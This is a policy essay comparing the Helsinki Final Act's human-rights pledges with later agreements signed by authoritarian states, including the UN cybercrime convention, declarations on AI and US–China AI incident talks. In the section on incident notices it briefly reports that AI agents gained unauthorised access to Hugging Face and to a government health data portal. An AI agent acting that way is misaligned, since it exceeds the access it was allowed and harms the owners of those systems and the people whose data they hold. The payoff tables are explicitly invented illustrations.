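Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) examines individual treaties and specific rights, including fair trials, women's equality and freedom from torture, across most of the world's countries. Governments that mean to behave well may be quicker to ratify, which would make a treaty look more effective than it is, so Simmons used statistical techniques designed to correct for this. She found that treaties improved some practices, mainly in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. The treaties added little in stable democracies, and few people in stable autocracies could safely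 use them.

Part of the disagreement was about measurement. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, pointed out that the repression scores come from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff look harder for abuses than they once did and count more acts as abuse. A government could therefore behave a little better and still get the same score. Fariss built a statistical model that lets the standard change over time and applied it to data from 1949 to 2010. By this measure, respect for rights improved, and states that had ratified the UN convention against torture had better records than those that hadn't, whereas earlier studies had found the reverse. This removes one reason to think that treaties do harm, but it doesn't prove that ratification caused the better records.

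*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which pooled the findings of 224 studies of treaties on all subjects, is less encouraging. It found that trade and finance treaties generally had their intended effects but human-rights treaties did not. Of the design features it examined, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make a treaty more effective, and the Final Act had none.

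The Soviet record fits Simmons's pattern fairly well. For ten years, citizens of the Soviet bloc lived in stable autocracies, where invoking the Final Act could lead to a labour camp, and their governments' conduct got worse if anything. Once Gorbachev loosened controls, people who already knew the text could use it at much lower risk. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's finding fits too, since nearly everything the monitors achieved before 1985 depended on people abroad. But both findings are averages over many countries, so they can't show what would have happened in the Soviet bloc if it had not signed.

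## Later agreements that asked authoritarian states for human-rights pledges

Authoritarian governments have signed many human-rights promises since 1975, some of them much stricter than the Final Act. North Korea joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1981, and China signed it in 1998. Both countries and Russia have also signed a United Nations cybercrime treaty that contains human-rights clauses, and China has endorsed several declarations on AI. These cases show what such governments will accept and how useful their promises are afterwards, but they can't show what would have happened in Europe without Helsinki.

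### A Helsinki process for North Korea

In October 2004 the United States adopted the North Korean Human Rights Act, in which Congress urged the administration to explore a regional human-rights dialogue modelled on the Helsinki process. One possible forum was the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which the two Koreas, the United States, China, Russia and Japan had been holding in Beijing since August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. The others offered energy and better relations, and the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking. In February 2007 the six governments set up five working groups, including one, chaired by Russia, on a regional peace and security mechanism.

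None of the working groups in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear program dealt with human rights in general, although Japan pressed North Korea about the Japanese citizens its agents had abducted. In January 2008 Jay Lefkowitz, President George W. Bush's envoy for human rights in North Korea, argued publicly that Washington should link human rights to the security and economic questions. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, replied that he had no say in American policy on the talks. The six governments held their last round in December 2008, and North Korea withdrew in April 2009.

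The idea came back several times. In 2013 the South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, proposed a north-east Asian initiative that would start with easier subjects such as nuclear safety and disaster relief, but North Korea did not join. In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that North Korea was committing crimes against humanity and recommended that states in the region consider following examples such as the Helsinki process. North Korea rejected the commission's report. In June 2018 Kim Jong Un secured a summit with the American president, Donald Trump, in Singapore. Their joint statement included Trump's promise of security guarantees but nothing about human rights.

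The six-party talks in Beijing produced no Helsinki-style agreement partly because none of the governments there insisted on one. In the Geneva negotiations over the Final Act, the nine European Community states had held out for the humanitarian texts while Washington was largely indifferent. In Beijing, the Americans put nuclear weapons first, China and Russia did not want to discuss human rights, and the South Korean government of the time usually abstained on UN resolutions about North Korea's record.

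The North also had less to gain than Brezhnev. Each Korean state claimed the whole peninsula, so neither wanted a text confirming the line between them. This may be changing, because in January 2024 Kim abandoned the goal of reunification and called for the constitution to name the South as the North's principal enemy.

North Korea also had more to lose than the Soviet Union. Soviet citizens in 1975 could hear foreign radio and occasionally meet a Western diplomat, whereas the North Korean state depends on keeping out nearly all such contact. In the invented figures used earlier for the Soviet decision, the East lost 10 points if the rights text took effect. North Korea's loss would be far larger, so even a small chance of the text taking effect would outweigh a security guarantee.

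As a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, North Korea has already promised more than a new Helsinki-style agreement would require. In August 1997, after a UN human-rights body criticised it, the government announced that it was withdrawing from the Covenant. The UN replied that the treaty has no withdrawal clause and that a party could leave only if all the others agreed. In 2001 North Korean officials answered questions from the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant. But Yuri Orlov's method required citizens who could quote an agreement to officials and report the result abroad, and no group is known to have done this openly inside North Korea.

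### China's signature and Charter 08

China signed the Covenant while it wanted Western governments to stop criticising it at the UN. In most years since 1990, those governments had sponsored a resolution on China at the UN Commission on Human Rights in Geneva. China had always defeated it but disliked the yearly campaign. On 12 March 1998 Qian Qichen, the foreign minister, announced that China would sign. Within days the Clinton administration said it would not sponsor a resolution that spring. The European Union had already decided not to. China signed on 5 October.

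In December 1998 Chinese courts sentenced Xu Wenli, Wang Youcai and Qin Yongmin, who had tried to organise an opposition party, to between 11 and 13 years in prison. The United States again sponsored a resolution in 1999. China had gained one year without a US-sponsored resolution in Geneva and some goodwill before a presidential visit, and had given up little in return.

The signature committed China to little because it has never ratified the Covenant. Under treaty law, a state that has only signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't have to carry out the treaty's provisions or report to the Human Rights Committee. Chinese officials have said for more than twenty years that they are preparing to ratify. In 2001 China ratified the companion covenant on economic and social rights, but stated that it would apply the trade-union clause in line with its own law.

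The UN Human Rights Committee can question Chinese officials about Hong Kong, where the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has applied since British rule. In 2022 the Committee called for the repeal of Hong Kong's national security law, and the authorities refused.

The Final Act had an advantage over a treaty here because it needed no ratification. The Soviet Union's promises took effect the day Brezhnev signed them, and a review was already scheduled.

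Chinese citizens tried to hold their government to its human-rights promises. In December 2008, for the sixtieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 303 people published Charter 08, named after the Czechoslovak Charter 77. They noted that the government had signed both UN human-rights covenants and written respect for human rights into the constitution in 2004, but complained that most of this progress existed only on paper. More than 10,000 people eventually added their names, although censors removed the text from Chinese websites.

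Police detained Liu Xiaobo, a literary critic who had helped write and circulate the charter, two days before its planned publication. On 25 December 2009 a Beijing court sentenced him to 11 years for "inciting subversion of state power" and cited the charter as evidence. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in July 2017.

Charter 08 went further than its model, Charter 77, whose signatories said they had no political programme and asked the state to obey its own laws. Charter 08 included nineteen proposals, among them competitive elections, independent courts and a federal republic, so a prosecutor could present it as a plan to replace the system. Liu might still have been imprisoned for a more modest charter, since Czechoslovak and Soviet courts imprisoned people for far less ambitious documents.

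The foreign response was also weaker than it had been under the Helsinki process. China faced no upcoming conference at which thirty-four other governments would ask about Liu by name. Václav Havel, a former president and Charter 77 spokesman, took a letter of protest to the Chinese embassy in Prague in January 2010. Brezhnev had needed Western grain and credit, but by 2010 smaller democracies were afraid of losing China as a customer. After Liu won the Nobel Peace Prize, China froze political relations with Norway, although the prize committee is independent of the Norwegian government. To restore relations, Norway declared in December 2016 that it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests.

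### Russia's treaty on cybercrime

In the cybercrime negotiations, the push for a new treaty came from the authoritarian governments. The democracies already had the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001. It had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia never joined, although it belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022. It objected chiefly to an article that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees.

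Moscow wanted a UN treaty that gave governments more control. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin negotiations. The United States and EU members voted against. Russia's 2021 draft would have criminalised online extremism and incitement to subversive activity. During the talks, China proposed making it a crime to spread false information that could cause serious social disorder. Combined with a duty to help other states' investigators, clauses like these could have drawn foreign police into cases about political speech.

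After losing the vote, the democracies negotiated to limit the damage. They kept the political offences out, so the list of crimes consists mainly of hacking, online fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. They also obtained a clause under which nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, and another that lets a state refuse help if it has good reason to think a request is meant to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) explains that investigators' powers must be limited and supervised, and that people must have access to remedies. Each state's own law largely determines how strict the supervision is.

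On 8 August 2024, just before the negotiating committee approved the text, Iran demanded a vote on deleting the clause about suppressing human rights. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia, India, North Korea, Libya and Venezuela were among the 23. Motions against other safeguards also failed. Neither Iran nor any other state then blocked the text, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December.

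Most of these states signed anyway. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a list of signatories in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Iran, Russia, North Korea, Libya and Venezuela signed on 25 October 2025, the day the convention opened for signature in Hanoi. China, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union signed the same day, and Germany, Canada and India followed in 2026. By early November 2026, 95 states had signed, according to Diario Libre. The United States had not, and its State Department told The Record after the Hanoi ceremony that it was still reviewing the treaty.

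These governments voted to remove the human-rights clause but joined the convention anyway, and in return they got help with investigations. The convention lets a state ask another to preserve electronic data quickly, before a suspect can delete it, and creates a network of contacts who can take urgent requests at any hour. Getting evidence from abroad under the older procedures can take months or years, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026). Indonesia lost more than $500 million to online fraud and illegal gambling in 2025.

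Governments also gained prestige. Vietnam News Agency's *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* presents the country as a leader in international co-operation because it hosted the signing ceremony and ratified early. Critics questioned the choice of host. Human Rights Watch counted at least 40 arrests in Vietnam in the year of the signing, some for online dissent, according to TRT World's *UN cybercrime treaty to be signed in Vietnam*.

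### Objections to the cybercrime treaty

The most serious criticism concerns evidence sharing, which extends well beyond the listed computer crimes. States can request electronic evidence about any "serious" crime, meaning one that carries a sentence of at least four years. In many countries, criticising the government qualifies. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, warns that governments could raise their penalties for speech to qualify for foreign help. A state can also ask that the person under investigation not be told. Microsoft, Meta and other companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord have called the agreement a "surveillance treaty".

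FIRE points to a Malaysian bill of 2026 that provides for up to seven years in prison for some kinds of manipulated content. The bill came after Malaysia signed the cybercrime convention, but this doesn't show that the convention caused it, since governments had been passing such laws for years. The convention is still dangerous because its main provisions give police new ways to obtain information, while its rights clauses only restrict their use. In 1975, by contrast, the authoritarian signatories gained recognition of frontiers that had already been settled, and the rights promises were new and could be used against them.

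By November 2026 three states had ratified the convention: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three rejected the paragraph that allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images, saying they conflict with Islamic law and Qatari values. Vietnam declared that it would apply the convention according to its own constitution and laws, much as Bulgaria wanted to do with the humanitarian basket in 1974.

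The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. A conference of the parties will then review how states carry it out, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. In January 2026, states failed to agree on the rules for that conference. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a dispute over which private organisations may attend, how long their accreditation should last and when they may speak. Some proposals would also restrict references to the situation in particular countries. No rule stopped Arthur Goldberg from naming persecuted dissidents at Belgrade, although Soviet diplomats complained when he did.

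### Declarations on AI

UNESCO's 193 members, including China and Russia, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. States do not have to ratify it. The United States had left UNESCO by then. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence contains the most specific human-rights sentence in any worldwide text on AI: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." When China agreed to this, it had spent years building a vast network of surveillance cameras, and its police in Xinjiang had used software to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation. It could agree because the text doesn't define either term and is not binding. A government that describes its cameras as crime prevention can say it has no mass surveillance.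 Members report on their progress every few years, and UNESCO helps them assess how ready they are, but no one has the power to investigate a complaint.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI without a vote. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that they can't operate in compliance with international human-rights law. This is a demanding standard, but the Assembly created no procedure for applying it.

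Twenty-eight countries, including China, the United States and Saudi Arabia, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Russia was absent. The signatories were mainly concerned with the risks of the most advanced systems and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). They listed human rights among the issues that need to be addressed, along with transparency, fairness, privacy and several others, but no state promised to change how it treats people.

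At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that referred to protecting democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. China did not sign it. China attended the ministerial meeting the next day but did not sign the statement that 27 countries and the EU signed there.

China signed the Paris summit's statement of February 2025, which called for AI based on human rights. The United States and Britain refused, for reasons that had little to do with the human-rights wording. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation, and Britain wanted more in the statement on security and global governance. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, also produced a voluntary declaration.

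China is willing to sign some texts that mention human rights. Its officials have long maintained that economic development is the most important human right, and they can accept a general reference to human rights on that understanding. "Democratic values" may be harder for them to accept, though China could have had other reasons for not signing in Seoul.

### The Council of Europe's convention

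The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life (Council of Europe, 2024). For example, they must protect judicial independence and fair access to public debate. The preamble opposes arbitrary surveillance and censorship.

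The convention has large exceptions. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, though those activities are supposed to respect international law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use. Each government must address the risks from private companies, but it can do so by either applying the treaty's principles to them or taking "other appropriate measures". SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying the obligations are so broad and full of caveats that they might be hard to enforce.

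*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) shows that early drafts of the convention were stronger. They would have regulated companies directly and given individuals the right to see relevant records, have a human review a decision and know when they were dealing with a machine. Negotiators removed all these provisions in July 2023. According to interviews in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), American officials wanted to focus on government uses of AI, partly because Congress had not settled its own approach to the private sector. The European Commission and many EU governments accepted a looser text in the hope of attracting more countries.

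None of these concessions were meant to bring in China or Russia. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted like-minded democracies to agree on how a democratic state should use AI, and that one interviewee described the treaty as a tool in the contest with rivals such as China. China, India and Russia did not take part in the talks. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, argues that if states with similar values needed exemptions this wide, states with conflicting values will find it even harder to agree on a binding text at the United Nations.

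The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories to the convention by 23 October 2026. They include the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and the European Union. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from the Berlin institute GPPi, calls American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. It adds that the parties will have to design most of the compliance procedure after the treaty takes effect.

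### Membership and use compared

| Text | What governments were offered | What they pledged on rights | Binding? | Who reviews compliance? | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights covenant (China's signature, 1998) | A year without a Western resolution in Geneva | A full list of civil and political rights | Yes, after ratification | A committee of experts, for states that ratify | China signed but has not ratified; Russia is a party |
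| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | A part in setting a world standard, and technical help | No social scoring or mass surveillance | No | Governments report on themselves | Both accepted |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | A place in talks on advanced AI | To address human rights among other issues | No | Nobody | China only |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Common rules with similar states | AI use consistent with rights and democracy, with security exempt | Yes, after five ratifications | A conference of the parties, with methods undecided | Neither |
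| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Evidence from abroad, and prestige | Not to use the treaty to suppress rights | Yes, after forty ratifications | A conference of the parties, with rules in dispute | Both signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | A part in a broad coalition on AI | To promote AI based on human rights | No | Nobody | China only |

China joined the non-binding texts, but neither China nor Russia joined the Council of Europe's binding treaty devoted to rights. They could not have joined it in 2024 even if they had wanted to. A state outside the Council that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation, which the parties can approve only once the treaty is in force. The two countries' absence is therefore weak evidence that stronger pledges deter states from joining.

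The Council of Europe's members provide a fairer test, because they all had a seat and a vote. Of the 46 members, 19 are outside the European Union, and all of those have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Azerbaijan and Türkiye both signed the UN cybercrime convention on its first day, so they weren't avoiding technology treaties in general. This suggests that the subject of rights deters some authoritarian governments, even with a wide security exemption. Four countries are a small sample, though, and Monaco and Serbia hadn't signed the cybercrime convention by September 2026 either.

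Authoritarian governments sometimes joined agreements despite strict human-rights wording. North Korea joined a covenant with far stronger promises than anything in the AI texts, and Russia and Iran signed a cybercrime treaty containing a clause they had tried to delete. They apparently expected, as the Soviet leaders had in 1975, that nobody could hold them to these commitments. They accepted the rights language when the rest of the agreement was useful to them.

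Of these promises, China's 1998 signature came closest to being used the way the Final Act was. Liu and his co-signatories cited it to their government and attracted attention abroad, but there was no regular meeting where other states could press their case, and those states had less to bargain with. The AI declarations have produced no comparable movement. A Chinese citizen could quote UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance to an official, but no foreign government would be obliged to take up the complaint.

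The cybercrime treaty's safeguards may be useful in a different way, by letting states refuse political requests for data. If the treaty takes effect and a government asks Germany for data about an exiled critic, German officials can refuse without waiting for that government to change its behaviour or for the conference to agree on its rules. But they have to recognise that the request is political, and a ministry that wants the data will probably describe the critic as a fraudster.

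## Whether a similar package could bring authoritarian states into an AI agreement

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The agreement is modest, and none of its reported terms concerns human rights. But it shows what the two governments were willing to discuss, and any larger package would have to build on it.

### The American–Chinese talks

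On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, said that Bessent and He Lifeng, a vice-premier, had held the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks. The same officials were therefore responsible for negotiating both tariffs and AI.

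Xi Jinping then spent three days in Washington. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Only the American statement used Donald Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the two statements, which covered military crisis communications, tariffs, coal, rare earths, fentanyl and Iran as well as AI. The report doesn't mention surveillance, censorship or the treatment of citizens. The closest phrase is in China's account of the leaders' meeting, which refers to jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI". A European diplomat could take "abuse" to include using AI to track dissidents, while a Chinese diplomat could take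 it to include using AI to help them.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes China's account as calling for human control of AI in general without mentioning limits on military systems.

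It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He had apparently not held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

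Some people have already compared these talks with Helsinki, but only with its military commitments, not its human-rights ones. In an article for War on the Rocks (2026), Lonergan calls the Final Act a "paradigmatic example" of confidence-building measures and treats the incident channel as another example. She points out that the new arrangements are not arms control because they have no means of enforcement or verification.

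### A sample package

The package below is a hypothetical for testing the idea, not a summary of any government's proposal. It also goes far beyond what the United States and China are likely to accept soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a "grand bargain" on AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

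| Part | What each state would promise | Closest part of the Final Act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | To report serious AI incidents within a day, announce very large training runs in advance, keep the most dangerous development within limits, and admit inspectors | Notice of military exercises | Treaty |
| Access | To license agreed chips, rent out computing power, and share models and safety research with states that admit inspectors | Trade and science | Treaty |
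| Rights | Not to use AI to pick out people by ethnicity or religion or to track peaceful critics, and to protect anyone who reports a breach | Principle VII and the humanitarian basket | Politically binding |
| Follow-up | To publish the whole text at home, answer questions about particular cases, and meet every year | Publication and follow-up clauses | Politically binding |

Even the incident notices would need a lot of drafting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that governments notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Agents built with OpenAI's models had recently done this to the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to Australia, to a government health data portal. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report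 such incidents. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also wants the two countries to align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report.

The definition of an AI incident would have to exclude political speech. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks partly in terms of the Communist Party's own security. In the cybercrime negotiations, China wanted to criminalize spreading some kinds of false information, and it might want to count a chatbot's criticism of the party as an AI incident.

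There may be some narrow common ground on limits. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected a general slowdown and said that "development is paramount". But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. Gao and Amodei disagree about the general pace of AI, but a limit on systems that redesign themselves without supervision could satisfy much of what each has said.

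Giving states access to chips could undermine the agreement's safety commitments, because a chip that runs a hospital's software can also help train a dangerous model. The supplying states could reduce this risk by sending chips only to data centres that inspectors may visit, which would also give a government that wanted the chips a reason to admit the inspectors.

The rights part would bind every signatory, including the United States, whose police and immigration agencies also use face recognition and large collections of personal data. American officials would have to answer questions about these practices at the yearly meeting. Otherwise, the pledges would look as one-sided to Beijing as the Jackson–Vanik amendment did to Moscow.

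### Whether Beijing would accept it

In the earlier invented example, the East signed because it saw only a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 points to the rights text. A government that has studied the Helsinki Final Act may think the chance is much higher. The Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse for three decades, and in 2013 it warned officials against "universal values" and Western ideas of civil society in an internal directive, Document Number Nine.

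Suppose China puts the chance at 80 per cent, and so expects to lose 8 points. Suppose too that access is worth as much to China as the frontier text was to the East, and that the West loses 2 points by granting it. Unlike the 1975 example, an AI package also has a safety part that benefits both sides, here by 5 points each. These numbers are also invented.

| | China | United States and allies |
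|---|---|---|
| Safety | +5 | +5 |
| Access | +6 | −2 |
| Rights, with an 80% chance of taking effect | −8 | +4 |
| Whole package | +3 | +7 |
| Safety alone | +5 | +5 |

China gains from the whole package, but it gains more from a safety agreement alone. If it believes that Washington will eventually settle for that, it will refuse the rest and wait. Washington could threaten to walk away, but it would lose 5 points by doing so, and Beijing would know that.

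The safety benefit therefore gives China no reason to accept the rights pledges, however large it is, because China would get it either way. Only benefits that China cannot get without the pledges can offset them. In the example, that benefit is access. Beijing prefers the whole package to safety alone only if 6 − 10*p* is above zero, where *p* is the chance that the pledges take effect. That means *p* must be below 60 per cent, the same limit as in the Soviet case.

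In 1974, Western governments could credibly threaten to leave the negotiations because they could do without the summit Brezhnev wanted. The same threat would be less credible from a government that believes AI could cause a catastrophe, because it would have more to lose if the talks failed.

The supplying states could offer more access. At 80 per cent, that access would have to be worth more than 8 points to China, and the West would probably lose more by granting it. They could also ask for narrower pledges. If these halved both China's possible loss and the West's gain, China would get 7 points, compared with 5 from safety alone. But the West would get 5 − 2 + 2, or 5 points, so it would gain nothing by adding rights.

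Narrow pledges make sense for both sides only if one side gains more from them than the other loses. Protection for people who report breaches might qualify, because an engineer who can safely tell inspectors about a hidden training run makes the safety limits more reliable for both China and the United States. If that raised the value of the safety part by one point for each side, both would prefer the narrow package to safety alone. Beijing would get no comparable benefit from a ban on tracking critics.

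The 80 per cent figure is open to dispute. Historians disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to the end of communist rule, and a Chinese official who had read the sceptics would choose a lower number. He could also cite how little Charter 08 achieved inside China. But a working ban on AI surveillance would remove one of the tools that keep such movements small. Beijing might therefore think the pledges were unlikely to take effect and still fear what it would lose if they did.

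### Include rights, leave them out, or begin among democracies

The best argument for including human rights is that the agreement itself could aid repression. Chips and models that China gets through its access provisions could make Chinese surveillance cheaper and more thorough, whereas the 1975 declaration on frontiers did not help the KGB watch anyone. A government that supplies computing power to a police state therefore has a stronger duty to ask what the police will do with it.

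Supporters of this position can add that authoritarian governments often sign rights clauses when the rest of the agreement is useful to them, as Russia and Iran did with the cybercrime convention. A clause that looks harmless at signing can become useful later, when a different leader wants something new. Without it, negotiators would then have to start from nothing.

The usual objection is that governments sign human-rights clauses because they expect them to fail, and a pledge that everybody expects to fail may only make the government that signs it look respectable. Supporters reply that people made the same objection in 1975, and that the signatories' expectations did not stop Orlov and delegates at the later review meetings from using the text. This reply is fair, but what followed Helsinki also depended on a good deal of luck, including Gorbachev's rise to power.

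People who want an AI agreement limited to technical safety think negotiators should not use their bargaining power on rights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of such an agreement. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The coalition would also monitor smaller runs from 10^22 operations upwards, register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. The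 draft has no equivalent of the Helsinki Final Act's humanitarian basket.

If the danger is nearly as great as MIRI believes, its choice to leave out human rights is easy to defend. An agreement without China would fail, every additional demand gives Beijing a reason to refuse or delay, and freedom of expression would not help people killed in a catastrophe. There are also good precedents in agreements between Washington and Moscow. They set up their hotline in 1963 without discussing political prisoners, and their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had inspectors but no human-rights clause. Lonergan traces how the hotline led to Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals in 1987, which the two governments extended to cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the line in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

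Verifying an AI treaty would depend more on people than verifying a missile treaty does. Inspectors can count missiles and chips, but to learn what a small research team had discussed, they would need someone who was in the room and willing to talk. The safety-only position therefore has trouble excluding rights completely, because at least one right, protection for people who report breaches, is part of making the limits work. MIRI's supporters can accept that protection without accepting the other rights commitments.

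Democracies could avoid the bargain with Beijing by first making an agreement among themselves. They could agree on strict rules for surveillance as well as safety, with no authoritarian veto, and then offer membership to other states on the same terms. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and only states that accepted the rules would get access to that supply.

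The United States made a tentative start in November 2026, when it signed a joint AI declaration with nine other countries, which one reporter said dealt with supply chains. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Yicai.

Her complaint was predictable and doesn't prove that the approach would fail. Earlier treaties give more reason to worry. Democracies weakened the Council of Europe's AI convention just to keep one another in it, and their own cybercrime treaty did not stop Russia from getting a rival one at the United Nations. An AI agreement among democracies alone would leave out China, the second-largest AI power, whose laboratories could continue doing whatever the members had forbidden. The members might then abandon their own limits.

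Supporters of starting with democracies have a stronger case on rights than on safety. A democratic government that stops using AI to track peaceful protesters protects its own citizens whatever China does, but stopping dangerous research protects them much less if a rival continues it. This suggests starting rights standards among democracies and including China in safety limits from the beginning.

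### What China wants

Moscow had asked for a European security conference for twenty years. China's closest equivalent to that demand is probably its claim to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to handle the island carefully, and according to Beijing, Trump repeated that he does not support its independence. But West Germany had accepted the Oder–Neisse line in its own treaty before the diplomats met in Geneva. Taiwan has made no comparable concession, so AI negotiators could not offer China one.

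Access to computing power is a more realistic incentive, and it became more valuable in November, when Washington introduced rules to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Before the change, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting chips abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which gives these estimates, reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of violating understandings between the two countries' leaders. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

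China wants the restrictions to stop, but it is less clear how much it wants American chips. The best chip it could buy under licence in November was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of orders. He thought China was building its own supply and was "probably many years behind". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the shortage of orders suggests that China would accept some delay to avoid depending on a supplier that can cut it off. Frontier recognition had no such drawback for Brezhnev, because no American official could revoke it once the West had given it.

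Washington isn't offering this access in exchange for concessions on safety or rights. Bessent kept chips out of the September proposal, and in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) he calls America's technological lead its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Many American officials would consider the sample package's offer of access a serious mistake, whatever China promised in return.

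China also wants recognition as an equal in setting the rules. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua. Granting China an equal place would be a much smaller concession for the West than chips. The West would probably get less in return, since China already has a seat in every forum that matters to it except those that democracies have formed among themselves.

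### Who would ask for rights

The nine European Community states insisted on the humanitarian texts in Geneva, while Kissinger told Moscow that the texts would not amount to much. Europe has no seat in the US-China talks between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, so it cannot insist on human-rights commitments there if Washington is indifferent to them.

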